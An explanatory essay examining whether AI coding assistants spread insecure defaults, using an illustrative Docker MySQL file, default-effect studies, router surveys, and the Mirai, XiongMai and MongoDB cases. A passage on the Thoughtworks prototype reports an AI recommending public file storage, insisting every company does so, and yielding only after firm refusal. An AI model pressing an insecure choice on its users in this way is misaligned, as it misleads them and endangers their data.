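# AI-Generated Configurations as a Source of Insecure Defaults

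## Defaults, configurations and the argument in outline

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write software for people who describe what they want in ordinary language. This software includes settings such as passwords, network ports and rules about who may read which files. Some security researchers worry that many people use these settings unchanged, and that some are unsafe in the way that factory passwords on routers and cameras once were.

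Suppose that someone building a small web shop needs a place to keep her orders. She asks an assistant for a MySQL database in Docker. MySQL is a widely used database program. Docker is a tool that runs programs in containers, and a container is a self-contained package that holds a program together with everything it needs, so that it behaves the same way on any machine. The assistant replies with a short file:

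```yaml
services:
  db:
    image: mysql:latest
    environment:
      MYSQL_ROOT_PASSWORD: rootpassword
      MYSQL_DATABASE: mydb
      MYSQL_USER: myuser
      MYSQL_PASSWORD: mypassword
    ports:
      - "3306:3306"
    volumes:
      - db_data:/var/lib/mysql
volumes:
  db_data:
```

She saves the file, runs one command, and has a working database within minutes. The file's wording is illustrative, but the scene is based on a test in Check Point Research's *Inside GoBruteforcer* (2026), in which two assistants gave nearly identical answers to this kind of request.

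The `image` line names the software to download, here the newest version of MySQL, which she asked for. Almost everything below it is a setting she didn't mention.

The first of the four `environment` lines sets the password for root, MySQL's master account, which can do anything to the database. The second creates an empty database called mydb. The last two create another account, myuser, for the shop's software to log in with, and the MySQL manual specifies that this account gets full powers over mydb. She needed passwords of some kind, but they didn't have to be these. Oracle, which develops MySQL, publishes its own container image. If the user doesn't set a root password, that image generates a random one, prints it in the log and requires the user to change it before normal work can begin. The manual recommends this method. Docker's beginner guide, *Use containerized databases*, prints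 a file much like the one above, including a sample password, but tells readers to replace the password with a secure one.

The `ports` line, `3306:3306`, makes Docker forward traffic from a port on her machine (the first number) to a port inside the container (the second). A port is a number that tells a computer which of its programs an incoming connection is for, and MySQL normally uses 3306. Docker forwards traffic from all of the machine's network interfaces unless the user specifies otherwise, according to Docker's *Publishing and exposing ports*. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this behaviour "insecure by default" because it opens the port to the outside world as well as to the machine itself. Writing `127.0.0.1:3306:3306` or deleting the line would have kept outsiders away. Even without the line, the shop's software could still have reached the database if it runs in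 a container on the same Docker network.

If she runs the file on a laptop behind a home router, strangers usually can't reach the port, but if she runs it on a rented server with a public address and no separate firewall, anyone on the internet can try to log in.

The `volumes` lines store the data outside the container, so deleting the container doesn't delete the orders. This is a sensible choice, though she didn't ask for it either. It has a side effect that is easy to miss. MySQL applies the account settings only when it first starts on empty storage, so if she edits the password in the file a month later and restarts, the old password still works.

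### Basic terms

A configuration is the set of choices that determines how a program runs without changing the program itself. For example, a bank and a web shop can run the same MySQL software but set different rules for who may log in, from where, and with what permissions. A generated configuration is one that an AI model produces by writing a file or running commands.

Such configurations involve much more than passwords. In *The VibeSec Reckoning*, Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at the software consultancy Thoughtworks took over a video-making prototype that a marketing colleague had built with AI tools. The AI recommended making the project's file storage public. When the team objected, the AI answered that every company does this, and it offered a private alternative only after the team firmly refused. Before running the code, the team also found that a service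 account (an account for software rather than a person) had a role that let it create access tokens for databases far outside its task.

A default is a setting that someone else chose and that applies unless the user changes it. The web shop's file contains several layers of defaults. MySQL's developers chose port 3306. Docker's developers decided that a port published without an address should open on every address. The assistant supplied the names and passwords but left out the address, so Docker's default applied. Calling the assistant's own lines defaults is itself part of the argument, though, because the user could have read and edited any of them before running the file.

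The two passwords are secrets, meaning values that grant access and must stay unknown to outsiders. A factory credential is a username and password that a manufacturer sets and that many copies of a product share. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes factory passwords as often simple and publicly documented, and typically identical across a vendor's systems or product line. Anyone with the manual therefore has the password. An assistant instead composes an answer to each request, so two customers end up with the same password only if their answers happen to coincide.

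The file is also a small piece of infrastructure as code, the practice of describing servers, networks and permissions in files that tools use to create them. NIST, the US standards institute, contrasts this practice with configuring hardware physically or using interactive tools. One file can build a single server or a thousand identical ones, and each server will have any mistakes the file contains. Konala, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Preventing Security Smells in AI-Generated Ansible Code*, point out that passwords written into such files, excessive permissions and missing access controls pass directly into the running systems.

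In the example a person still stood between the text and the live database, because she saved the file and typed the command. A coding agent can take over that step. It is an AI system that writes files, runs commands and can deploy software with little human input. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, distinguish six levels of autonomy, numbered from zero, according to what the AI may do and what the human must still approve:

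| Level | What the AI would do for the web shop | What its owner would approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Complete the line she is typing | Each suggestion |
| 1 | Write the file when she asks for it | Whether to use it |
| 2 | Propose edits across her whole project | Each set of changes |
| 3 | Start the database itself | Individual commands or risky steps |
| 4 | Build, test and submit the shop unattended | The finished result |
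| 5 | Begin maintenance work unprompted | General policies and exceptions |

The levels describe how someone uses an agent, so the same product can work at level 2 for one task and at level 4 for the next. At level 1 the password line at least appears on her screen, while at level 4 she may accept a working shop without having seen any configuration.

Vibe coding is building software by describing it to an AI while reading little or none of the code. The programmer Andrej Karpathy coined the term in February 2025 for his practice of accepting every change without looking at what had changed. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, reserves the term for that practice and uses "agentic programming" for letting an AI write all the code but still reviewing it. Jha and colleagues use vibe coding more loosely, for any development in which natural language is the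 main interface, regardless of how much review takes place. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing settings, because it matters a good deal whether anyone checked them. People who can't program can work this way on an app-building platform, which generates an application from a description and hosts it.

### The argument

Check Point Research argues that language models often reproduce sample configurations because they learn from public documentation and sample code, and that people who follow the models' instructions blindly then spread standard settings and common usernames to working servers. Koul and colleagues claim more broadly that AI agents favour the path of least resistance and therefore frequently recommend insecure configurations. The full argument has five premises.

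1. Most people keep the settings they are given.
2. When many reachable systems share an insecure setting, attackers can compromise them in bulk.
3. People often deploy what an assistant wrote without changing its settings, so its output works as a default.
4. One assistant gives many people the same or similar settings.
5. An appreciable share of those settings is insecure.

Therefore AI assistants set insecure defaults at scale.

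The opening premise is about people and settings in general, and it would apply to a phone or a pension plan as much as to a database. The premise about assistants needs separate evidence, because people might treat a file they requested, and could read, quite differently from a password preset in a router.

Similarity between answers matters because an attacker can reuse a password that works. If a thousand people use different weak passwords, an attacker who guesses one still has to guess the rest, but if they all share a password, one guess opens every database the attacker can reach. This point depends on the premise about bulk attacks. Without that premise, the conclusion could still be true, but it would describe many small risks.

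All five premises could be true and the conclusion still false if the premises were true of different settings. In the web shop's file, the name mydb may well be common to many users, and few of them will change it, but it does little harm. An assistant might also produce insecure settings that differ between users, or that most people notice and replace. For the argument to work, the same settings have to be kept, shared and insecure, and the systems that use them have to be reachable. In the example, the password and the port line together meet these conditions.

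"Most", "often" and "appreciable" carry no numbers, so the argument comes in weaker and stronger forms. Some invented figures show how the quantities combine. Say that a million people ask for a database and half of them run the file unchanged. Say that a tenth of those files contain a guessable password, and that a fifth of the resulting databases accept connections from the internet. Then

1,000,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 10,000

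databases are open to guessing. Fairly modest fractions still leave a lot of machines. But straight multiplication assumes that the fractions have nothing to do with one another, and they probably do. If beginners are both likelier to receive a weak password and likelier to keep it, the true number is higher. If beginners mostly run their databases on laptops at home, it is lower. The product also leaves out how many of the 10,000 share a password, which decides whether an attacker needs a handful of guesses or thousands.

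The conclusion also doesn't imply that assistants have made matters worse. Without an assistant, the owner of the web shop might have copied the sample file from Docker's guide, including its password. Determining whether assistants improve on what people would otherwise have done requires a comparison that none of the five premises includes.

### The moral claim

People who accept the argument often add that whoever sets defaults for many people has a duty to make them safe. This position is already established for manufacturers. CISA's *How Software Manufacturers Can Protect Customers by Eliminating Default Passwords* (2023) urged every technology maker to stop shipping default passwords, on the grounds that years of evidence had shown that relying on thousands of customers to change them was "insufficient". Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, applied the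 same principle to AI in March 2026. The Record reported his view that developers must design and train AI coding tools from the outset so that they don't introduce or spread vulnerabilities. His agency, which published a blog post alongside his speech according to Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*, wants such tools to be secure by default, meaning safe as delivered, with no action needed from the user.

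The duty follows from the five premises only with a further premise about obligation, because the five describe only what people do with settings, what assistants write and what attackers can exploit. One candidate is that those who can prevent harm to many people with little sacrifice should do so. Another is that those who invite others to rely on their choices must choose with care. CISA (2023) likewise combines a finding, that customers don't change their passwords, with a principle, that manufacturers should "take ownership of customer security outcomes", which it takes from separate guidance on secure software.

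Even with such a premise, the argument still has to identify who bears the duty, and the factual conclusion refers only to "AI assistants". A manufacturer chooses the factory password it ships and knows what it is, whereas no one at an AI company chose "mypassword" for the web shop. The company that trained the model, the company that built the coding tool around it and the shop owner who ran the file each had some part in the result, and the five premises give no basis for ranking them.

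It is also possible to accept either claim and reject the other. A person could accept all five premises but hold that whoever puts a system on the internet must check its settings first. Another could think that anyone who sets defaults for the public owes them safe ones, but deny that assistants set defaults, arguing that a file the user asked for and can edit is only a suggestion.

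## Why people keep the settings they are given

The first premise of the argument is that most people keep the settings they are given. Behavioural scientists call the tendency to keep a preselected option the default effect, and some of the best-known evidence for it comes from studies of pensions and organ donation. In an experiment, researchers can test whether the default itself changes the outcome by offering different people the same options with different defaults. They can't learn this from a count of unchanged passwords, since some people might have picked the same setting anyway.

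### Pensions and organ donors

Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a 401(k) plan, a retirement savings scheme that American employers run for their staff. They compared employees hired before and after the plan began enrolling new staff automatically unless they opted out. Employees were 50% more likely to take part when enrolment was the default, according to *When and why defaults influence decisions*, a review by Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019). Automatic enrolment also came with a preset contribution rate and a preset fund, which are closer to software settings. A substantial fraction of the new participants kept both, although few of the employees hired earlier had chosen that combination.

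Two years later the behavioural scientists Johnson and Goldstein, in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people in three ways whether they would donate their organs. Unless people said otherwise, the opt-in version counted them as non-donors and the opt-out version counted them as donors. A neutral version had no preset answer. Consent was 42% under opt-in, 82% under opt-out and 79% in the neutral version, according to *In the Literature* (2005), a summary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal.

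The neutral figure didn't differ significantly from the opt-out figure, so nearly the whole effect came from the opt-in default, which reduced consent to about half the rate seen when people had to answer. A router that works out of the box with the password "admin" resembles the opt-in version, because the owner has to change the password to get the safer outcome. One that won't start until its owner types a new password resembles the neutral version.

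The gap in consent is even wider between countries, with rates in the high nineties under opt-out and in the tens under opt-in. But registered consent doesn't always lead to a transplant. *Does changing defaults save lives?* (2019), a review of presumed-consent laws, treats the default as one of many factors that affect the number of organs donated, and stresses investment in the health care infrastructure that transplants need. A factory password affects the outcome much more directly, because anyone who knows it can log in if the device is reachable.

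Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets, covering 73,675 participants, that compared opt-in with opt-out. Preselecting an option raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations on average. In the 38 datasets where people made a yes-or-no choice, uptake rose by about 27 percentage points.

The results varied widely around the 27-point average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten showed no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default. The researchers estimated that about 98% of the variation reflected real differences between the studies, and the other 2% came from chance differences in who took part. Defaults had a larger effect on consumer choices and apparently a smaller one on environmental choices, but most of the variation remained after accounting for such differences. The average is therefore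 a poor predictor of the effect of a default on any particular setting. The review sorted its studies into consumer, environmental and health decisions, and had no category for computer security.

### Effort, advice and habit

People may keep an option they wouldn't have chosen for three reasons, which Jachimowicz and colleagues take from earlier research and call ease, endorsement and endowment. Each leads to somewhat different expectations about whether people will keep a default password or leave a port open.

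The most obvious reason is that keeping a preset option takes no effort, while changing it takes work. To change a router's password, the owner has to find the management page, log in and locate the right menu. A new Wi-Fi password also means reconnecting every device in the house. The owner of the web shop can replace `rootpassword` in seconds before the database first starts, but afterwards she has to learn a database command. Restricting the port takes only a small edit, so if effort were the only reason, people who understood that line would usually fix it.

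Endorsement means that people read a default as advice from someone who knows better. Madrian and Shea concluded that employees had kept the preset pension choices partly because they took those choices for investment advice. By the same reasoning, newcomers should tend to keep the port line, because they will assume that whoever wrote it had a reason. They may replace a password like `mypassword`, which looks like a placeholder, but keep a long string of random characters, which looks deliberate. Trust should matter too, and Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

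Endowment is the tendency to treat the preset option as something one already has and any change as a possible loss. With a working database, that loss could be large, because closing the port might cut off the shop's software and a new password might lock it out. If this explanation is right, somebody who leaves a setting alone on the first day should be even less likely to change it in the second month.

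To compare the three explanations, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained coders rate how strongly each study's design would have triggered each one. Defaults had larger effects in studies rated higher for endorsement or endowment, while the ratings for ease made no significant difference. This is fairly weak evidence against ease, because the coders were judging study designs, not measuring what participants thought, and few of the experiments made the default difficult to change. Johnson and Goldstein's respondents could switch with a single click, whereas Chile at one point required people who didn't want to be donors to produce a notarised statement. Changing a router's password takes more effort than a click but less than getting a statement notarised.

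The owner of a router or a database may also keep the default for the simpler reason that they don't know there is anything to decide. These experiments mostly exclude that possibility because their participants had the question in front of them.

### Counting unchanged settings

*Do users change their settings?* (2011) describes a study that Jared Spool, who researches how people use software, ran with colleagues in the early days of personal computers. They asked people to send in the file where Microsoft Word stored its settings. Of the several hundred who did, fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Autosave, which protects a document if the machine crashes, was off by default, and users told the team that Microsoft must have had its reasons. It was off because a programmer had filled the file with zeros, which meant "off", while he waited for someone to give him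 the real defaults, and nobody ever did.

The story is close to a pure case of endorsement, in which users deferred to a judgement that no one had made. It has weaknesses as a measurement, because Spool gave no exact sample size or date and the participants were self-selected.

A better documented study from the same era had very different results. Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996), in *User Customization of a Word Processor*, recruited 101 registered WordPerfect users, told them only that the study was about general use, and collected their settings after 28 days. Ninety-two percent had customised something, with an average of nine changes each. Thirty-seven percent had changed how often the program saved a backup, mostly to save more often.

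The two results conflict, and differences in software and sampling may account for some of the gap. For security, though, it matters more which settings people changed. In the WordPerfect study, 77% altered the bar of buttons they saw and used all day, and only 4% altered the menus. Even in this group of keen customisers, 63% left the backup interval alone. Heavy users changed the most. Page and colleagues also cite earlier research in which people said they customised software to match their own repeated work patterns, to stop something annoying or slow, or to make a new version behave like the old one. An open port is neither annoying nor slow, and it causes its owner no trouble until someone else finds it.

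The British comparison site Broadband Genie has repeatedly surveyed internet users about their home router settings. In 2018, 82% of 2,205 respondents had never changed the administrator password (ISPreview, *Survey Warns Many UK Broadband Routers Open to Security Threats*, 2018). The figure was 86% of 3,045 in 2024 (ISPreview, 2024) and 81% of 3,242 in 2025, according to *Think Home Wi-Fi Is Safe?* (Stahie, 2025), written for the security company Bitdefender. In the 2025 survey, 73% of respondents said their main reason for leaving the settings alone was that they didn't understand why they would need to change them.

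Many people who kept their router's default settings may have been right to do so. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) advises readers to take the results with "a sizeable pinch of salt", because most British households get their router from their internet provider, usually with a randomly generated password. Someone who keeps that password is keeping a default, but not one shared with thousands of strangers. The surveys are therefore good evidence that people leave router settings alone, but they don't reliably measure how many routers are easy to break into.

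Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025) surveyed 392 people, most of them in mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao, for *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*. About 61% said they mostly accept the default settings on new equipment, and the researchers estimated that 91% of the respondents' routers run on defaults. That estimate assumes that technicians leave the defaults in place, and it doesn't mean that 91% of the routers still have their original passwords. Among people who had set up a router of their own, 82 of 95 in the Chinese-language survey and 15 of 19 in the English one said they had changed its administrator password. Among those whose provider supplied the router and had a technician set it up, 48 of 120 in the Chinese-language survey and 6 of 20 in the English one said they had changed it.

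One likely reason is that many routers' set-up screens guide the owner through choosing passwords, much as the neutral version of the organ question made people answer. The new password isn't always an improvement. In most age groups, roughly a third of the Chinese-language respondents said they would choose a simple password that the router's strength meter accepts, such as "!Aa12345". The survey relied on people's own accounts and spread through the researchers' acquaintances, so its percentages don't describe router owners in general.

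### Half a million open devices

For *A Quantitative Analysis of the Insecurity of Embedded Network Devices* (2010), Ang Cui and Salvatore Stolfo of Columbia University scanned about 3.2 billion internet addresses for routers, printers, cameras and similar equipment. When their scanner identified one of 73 device types with a well-known factory password, it tried to log in with only that password. The login succeeded on 540,435 of 3,912,574 devices, or 13.8%. In a later paper, *Reflections on the Engineering and Operation of a Large-Scale Embedded Device Vulnerability Scanner*, they raised the count of such trivially vulnerable devices to more than 1.1 million.

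In April 2010 the researchers retested 102,896 devices that had accepted the factory password at the end of December. They could still reach 54,429, of which 96.75% still accepted it. Owners may have put some of the other 48,467 behind a firewall and only switched others off. Even if every missing device had been secured, 51% of the original group still accepted the factory password after four months. This is consistent with the idea that defaults become harder to change over time, but equally consistent with owners never having known about the default password.

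Cui and Stolfo called their large total of devices with factory passwords a conservative lower bound. About 86% of the devices they tested didn't let them in, which counts against the claim that most people keep factory passwords. However, people who make a device reachable from the internet may be more careful than average, and the scan couldn't reach equipment behind a home router.

The number of open devices overstates how many separate decisions left them open, because a few companies' practices, repeated across their customers, explain much of the total. Equipment issued by service providers made up 68% of the open devices, and more than 300,000 of them were on the networks of two internet providers in Asia. Attackers can exploit such devices no matter who chose the settings, as the Mirai botnet, a network of hijacked devices under one attacker's control, later showed.

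### Objections

Researchers and journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so the average of published studies can exaggerate an effect. In 2022 Maier and colleagues reanalysed a large body of research on nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open. After correcting for publication bias, they found no evidence that nudges work on average. Defaults are only one kind of nudge, and they could work well even if the average across all kinds is near zero. When Jachimowicz and colleagues checked the research on defaults alone, their correction suggested that eight studies with larger effects were missing, and adding them raised the estimate from 0.68 to 0.80. They advised caution, since such checks are less reliable when results vary as much as these do. The true size of the average effect of defaults is still uncertain, but Cui and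 Stolfo's count of half a million devices doesn't depend on it, because they logged in to the devices.

Defaults can matter even to people who know what outcome they want, because they may not see how a setting affects it. Hardly anyone wants strangers in their database, but a beginner may not connect that preference with the characters `3306:3306`. People also fail to act on views they hold. Columbia Business School, describing Johnson and Goldstein's 2003 study of organ donation, notes that 85% of Americans supported donation while 28% had signed a donor card. Firm preferences should still weaken the effect of defaults, as Johnson and Goldstein themselves argued about organ donation. Jachimowicz and colleagues suggest that firmer preferences might explain the weaker effects in environmental choices, although they had no data to test this.

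*The Limits of Defaults* (White and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample, in which the advantage of a default grew when people had to decide quickly and was trivial or absent when they had longer to think. If this carries over to software, the default effect will be strongest for people who are in a hurry to get something running.

Professionals also keep default settings, though some evidence suggests that administrators and programmers check settings that consumers ignore. The programmers and designers in Spool's sample had often changed more than 40% of their options, and only 2% of the enterprise network equipment in Cui and Stolfo's scan accepted a factory password. But 41% of office appliances such as printers and 55% of video conferencing units accepted one, compared with under 8% of home networking equipment. Offices seem to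 secure the devices that somebody regards as part of the network and forget the rest. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, people with a background in information technology were less likely to struggle with jargon, but about a third of them said they accept the defaults to get equipment working quickly and will change the settings later if necessary, more than double the share among other respondents.

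### How far the premise holds for security

It is roughly true that most ordinary users keep the settings they are given, though the WordPerfect study is an exception. The claim is too strong for passwords. The share of people or devices with the original password ranges from 14% in Cui and Stolfo's scan to 81% in the latest British survey, and depends heavily on who set up the equipment and whether anything prompted them to choose a password. The claim is best supported for settings that nobody asks the user about and that cause no trouble in daily use.

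The wider argument holds even if fewer than half of people keep the defaults. A rate of fourteen percent was enough to leave more than half a million devices open to anyone with a list of factory passwords. In the web shop example, the evidence suggests that the owner is more likely to change the password than the port line. She can see that `rootpassword` is a bad password, but nothing about `3306:3306` looks wrong, and the shop works with it in place.

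## How factory passwords built botnets

The best-documented case for the argument's premise about bulk attacks is Mirai, malware that appeared in August 2016 and took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, video recorders and home routers. In its original form, Mirai broke into devices only by logging in with factory credentials. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) traced its growth and attacks over seven months.

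### How Mirai spread

A device infected with Mirai picked internet addresses at random and checked whether anything there answered on the ports for Telnet, an old service for controlling a machine with typed commands. If something did, the malware tried ten username-and-password pairs, chosen at random from a built-in list of 62. When a pair worked, the device sent the address and the pair to a server that the attacker ran. A separate program then logged in, identified the type of system and installed a version of Mirai that would run on it. The new copy shut down rival malware and the Telnet service, then began scanning for more devices to infect while it waited for commands.

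If every pair was equally likely to come up, one visit had about a 16% chance (10 ÷ 62) of including the right pair for a vulnerable device. After ten visits the chance was about 83%, and after twenty it was about 97%. Visits were frequent. Ullrich (2017), in *An Update On DVR Malware*, connected a video recorder that still had its factory password to an ordinary business internet line and cut its power every five minutes to clear any infection. Over nearly 46 hours, 1,254 different addresses tried the correct password, about one every two minutes.

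Antonakakis and colleagues measured the Mirai botnet by monitoring 4.7 million internet addresses for its scans, which had a recognisable fingerprint. They counted the devices scanning at the start of each hour, because home devices change address so often that a running total of addresses would have reached 55 million. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and nearly 65,000 in its first 20 hours. It levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000 in September, peaked at 600,000 in late November, and fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

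Factory passwords don't fully explain the peak, which is the most quoted of these figures. *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, a summary by Bursztein, one of the paper's co-authors, credits the password list with compromising over 600,000 devices. But the paper itself links the November spike to a new version of Mirai, which exploited a flaw in the software that internet providers use to manage home routers remotely. The September figure of 200,000 to 300,000 devices is a better measure of what factory passwords could do alone.

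Most of the infected devices that the researchers could identify were security cameras, video recorders and home routers. The researchers could determine a device's type or maker from only 31.5% of the responses they collected, partly because Mirai shut down the services that would have identified the device.

Mirai's operators used it mainly for denial-of-service attacks, in which many machines send a target more traffic than it can handle. On 21 September 2016 they hit the website of the security journalist Brian Krebs with 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average attack on his site. The French hosting company OVH reported an attack of about a terabit per second from 145,000 devices, according to Bursztein. A month later an attack on Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, disrupted access to Amazon, Netflix, PayPal and Twitter. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attackers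 were probably targeting gaming services that used Dyn. They also think other machines may have joined in, because only 71% of the attacking addresses matched known Mirai devices. They recorded 15,194 Mirai attacks in the five months to February 2017.

Most of this harm fell on people who didn't own any of the devices. A camera could take part in an attack and still work normally, so its owner had little reason to check its settings.

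### The password list and its successors

Published counts of Mirai's password list range from 60 to 68. The source code, which its author released on 30 September 2016, has 62 entries, the number also given in CISA's *Heightened DDoS Threat Posed by Mirai and Other Botnets*. An article on the blog dailyddose (2017) points out that one entry is a duplicate, which leaves 61. There is probably a second duplicate, because the list in Cluley's *These 60 dumb passwords can hijack over 500,000 IoT devices* has 60 different username-password pairs. The figures in NETSCOUT's *Dipping Into The Honeypot* also imply 60. Bursztein gives 64 for the initial version and Krebs on Security (2016) gives 68 for the released code, but neither explains the difference. The released list is best described as 62 entries containing about 60 different pairs.

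At least two botnets spread this way before Mirai. Carna, which its operator used to scan the internet in 2012, had about 420,000 devices. Antonakakis and colleagues call it the first botnet of internet-connected devices built on default credentials. BASHLITE relied on six generic usernames and 14 generic passwords, and CISA cites an estimate by the network company Level 3 that BASHLITE controlled about a million devices. Mirai's list included most of BASHLITE's credentials and added others for particular routers and cameras, and its scanner was much faster.

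Once Mirai's code was public, other attackers extended its list of usernames and passwords. By February 2017 Antonakakis and colleagues had found 48 versions of the list, containing 371 different passwords between them. NETSCOUT, a network security company, set up decoy devices that recorded every login attempt. In September 2018 the devices recorded 1,065 different username and password pairs, 1,005 of which weren't on Mirai's original list. The five most common pairs were all on the original list, though, so attackers evidently still thought them worth trying two years later.

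The longer lists matter because a password doesn't have to be as common as "admin" to be worth including. An attacker can add another username and password pair with almost no effort, and the pair is useful if even a few thousand reachable devices use it.

### A password that owners couldn't change

One username and password on Mirai's list belonged to XiongMai, a company in Hangzhou that makes circuit boards and software for cameras and video recorders. Other companies built these parts into products sold under their own names. In *Mirai Botnet*, the security company Flashpoint estimated that more than 515,000 vulnerable XiongMai-based devices were reachable from the internet in October 2016.

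Owners could change the password on the device's web page, but this did not change the Telnet password. XiongMai had written the Telnet password into the firmware, the software built into the device, and had left out the tools for disabling it. Telnet also started automatically, and an ordinary owner had no practical way to turn it off.

Even a careful owner who changed every visible password would have remained exposed, so these half a million devices are poor evidence that people keep the settings they are given. They are still good evidence for the premise about bulk attacks, which doesn't depend on why a setting stays in place.

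XiongMai put much of the blame for the compromised devices on customers who failed to change their default passwords, according to AP's *Chinese firm issues webcam recall after massive cyberattack*. The company told Krebs on Security (2016) that it had switched Telnet off in devices made after September 2015, and that its products asked customers to change the password when they first logged in. It threatened legal action over what it called false statements.

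Xiongmai also announced a recall. AP and Krebs on Security said it covered millions of devices, whereas PYMNTS's *Hangzhou Xiongmai To Recall Webcams Linked To US Cyberattack* cites a Reuters report of up to 10,000. Two years later, Zach Wikholm of Flashpoint told Krebs on Security (2018) that the company apparently "never got around to it".

The Austrian security firm SEC Consult examined XiongMai's products again in 2018. According to SEC Consult's *Millions Of Xiongmai Video Surveillance Devices Can Be Hacked Via Cloud Feature*, the company had eventually fixed the flaws that Mirai used, but only in new products. The administrator's password was now blank, and the set-up process didn't require owners to choose one, despite what the company had said in 2016. A second, undocumented account had a fixed password and still worked after an owner had secured the first.

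SEC Consult found more than 100 brands that sold XiongMai equipment, generally without the manufacturer's name on the box or in the manual, so even a buyer who had read about the problem would have struggled to avoid it. XiongMai told Krebs on Security that it had removed the second account from newer firmware and that its app would prompt users to change the default password. The head of SEC Consult's laboratory said that, as far as he could tell, none of the fixes had appeared.

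### A simple model

The number of systems that an attacker can compromise through a shared password is roughly

N × r × u × m

where N is the number of systems deployed, r is the share reachable from the internet, u is the share of those with the setting unchanged, and m is the share of the remainder whose setting is on the attacker's list. Ullrich's recorder suggests why the model needs no further factor for the chance that an attacker finds a device. Any reachable device will receive the right guess before long.

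The XiongMai case supplies rough values. SEC Consult estimated from a small random sample that at least 9 million of the company's devices were online in 2018. Nobody could change the Telnet password on the affected models and it was on Mirai's list, so u and m were both 1. For the model to match Flashpoint's count of about half a million vulnerable devices, r has to be about 0.06:

9,000,000 × 0.06 × 1 × 1 = 540,000

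The value of r is approximate, because the two counts are two years apart and some of the newer devices had Telnet switched off. But the example is good enough to compare remedies. If owners had been able to change the password, and 14% of the reachable devices had kept it, the same share as in Cui and Stolfo's scan, the total would have been 75,600.

| Remedy | Factor it reduces | Assumed change | Devices still open |
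|---|---|---|---|
| Recall devices already sold | N | 10,000 fewer devices | 539,400 |
| Switch off remote login by default, or block it on the network | r | From 6% to 1% | 90,000 |
| Let owners change the password and urge them to | u | From 100% to 14% | 75,600 |
| Give each device its own random password | m | From 100% to almost 0 | Almost none |

Recalling 10,000 devices would have made hardly any difference, and recalling millions could have made a large one only if owners had returned their cameras. Random factory passwords help the most in this example because they work even if every owner ignores the settings. However, they must be properly random, and they don't prevent other ways of breaking into a device.

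Network operators can lower r without help from owners or manufacturers. In September 2016, Telefónica Colombia's network had more infected devices than any other, but by February 2017 the number had fallen by 98.5%. Antonakakis and colleagues took this as a sign that some operators had acted against Mirai, though they didn't establish what the company did.

A manufacturer can also raise r again. Mirai could infect XiongMai devices only if their ports were exposed, so home routers protected many of them. But the devices SEC Consult examined came with a cloud service switched on, which let owners watch their cameras from anywhere. It also let outsiders connect through the router if they could guess a device's identification number, and these numbers followed a predictable pattern. An attacker who also knew the blank password could therefore get into devices that Mirai couldn't reach.

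The model counts everyone who changes their password as safe, but some will choose a replacement that is also on the list. If a device forces its owner to choose a new password, u falls to zero in the model, yet a fair number of owners may pick something like "123456". A manufacturer can prevent this by rejecting common passwords, or by supplying a random one in the first place.

The factors can also depend on one another, as in the hypothetical web shop example. XiongMai chose both to leave Telnet running and to make the password unchangeable, so nobody could secure the devices that were easiest to reach.

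### The database ransoms of 2017

Server software had the same problem, even though the people who install it usually know more about computers than the average camera owner. MongoDB, a database program, didn't ask for a password unless an administrator turned that check on, and some older versions also accepted connections from any address by default. An administrator who installed one of those versions on a rented server and changed nothing could leave the database open for anyone on the internet to read or erase.

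At the end of 2016, the Dutch security researcher Victor Gevers found that intruders were deleting the contents of such databases and leaving notes that demanded payment in bitcoin. Other attackers copied the method. By the second week of January 2017, Gevers and another researcher, Niall Merrigan, had counted more than 27,000 affected servers. Some victims paid and got nothing back because the attackers had not kept a copy of the data.

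In the model's terms, m was 1, since there was no password to guess. The attackers only had to find the servers, which they could do with an ordinary internet scan. MongoDB's developers reduced r. Since version 3.6, released in late 2017, the program by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Administrators still have to turn on the password check.

Unlike the harm from Mirai, this harm fell on the servers' owners. They had a strong interest in protecting their data and still left their servers open, which suggests that many didn't know they had. The web shop's database is better protected because it has a password, but if that password is on an attacker's list, the shop's owner could lose her orders in the same way.

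### Botnets in 2025 and 2026

Attackers still guess passwords, but newer botnets usually exploit software flaws as well. FlyLegit has been spreading since late 2025 through weak Telnet passwords and known flaws, including a 2018 flaw in a home router. IntelFusions' *FlyLegit botnet hijacks Linux and IoT devices for DDoS* (2026) reports about 2,015 active machines in mainland China over six days in September 2026, which makes FlyLegit far smaller than Mirai.

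In March 2026, the security company Fortinet found C0XMO, a descendant of BASHLITE. The botnet also guesses weak passwords and exploits a router flaw, according to ASCII.jp's *DD-WRTルーターの脆弱性を悪用 新型ボットネット「C0XMO」の感染手口とは* (2026). Evooo1Bot, active since July 2026, reuses Mirai's attack code and guesses passwords for SSH, the encrypted successor to Telnet. It also exploits ten known flaws dating from 2007 to 2025, as Fortinet describes in ASCII.jp's *エッジデバイスを悪用し被害者を永続的なプロキシに変えるLinuxボットネット「Evooo1Bot」* (2026). Its operators can use the captured devices to launch attacks and relay their own traffic.

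Software flaws seem to matter more in the largest botnets. *Уязвимости с 2013 года и алгоритм RC4* (Antipov, 2026) links Dysphoria, a botnet of 200,000 devices, to flaws dating back to 2013. Aisuru grew mainly through flaws in routers and cameras and through a hijacked update server belonging to the router maker Totolink. The Chinese research group XLab put Aisuru's size at about 300,000 devices in September 2025.

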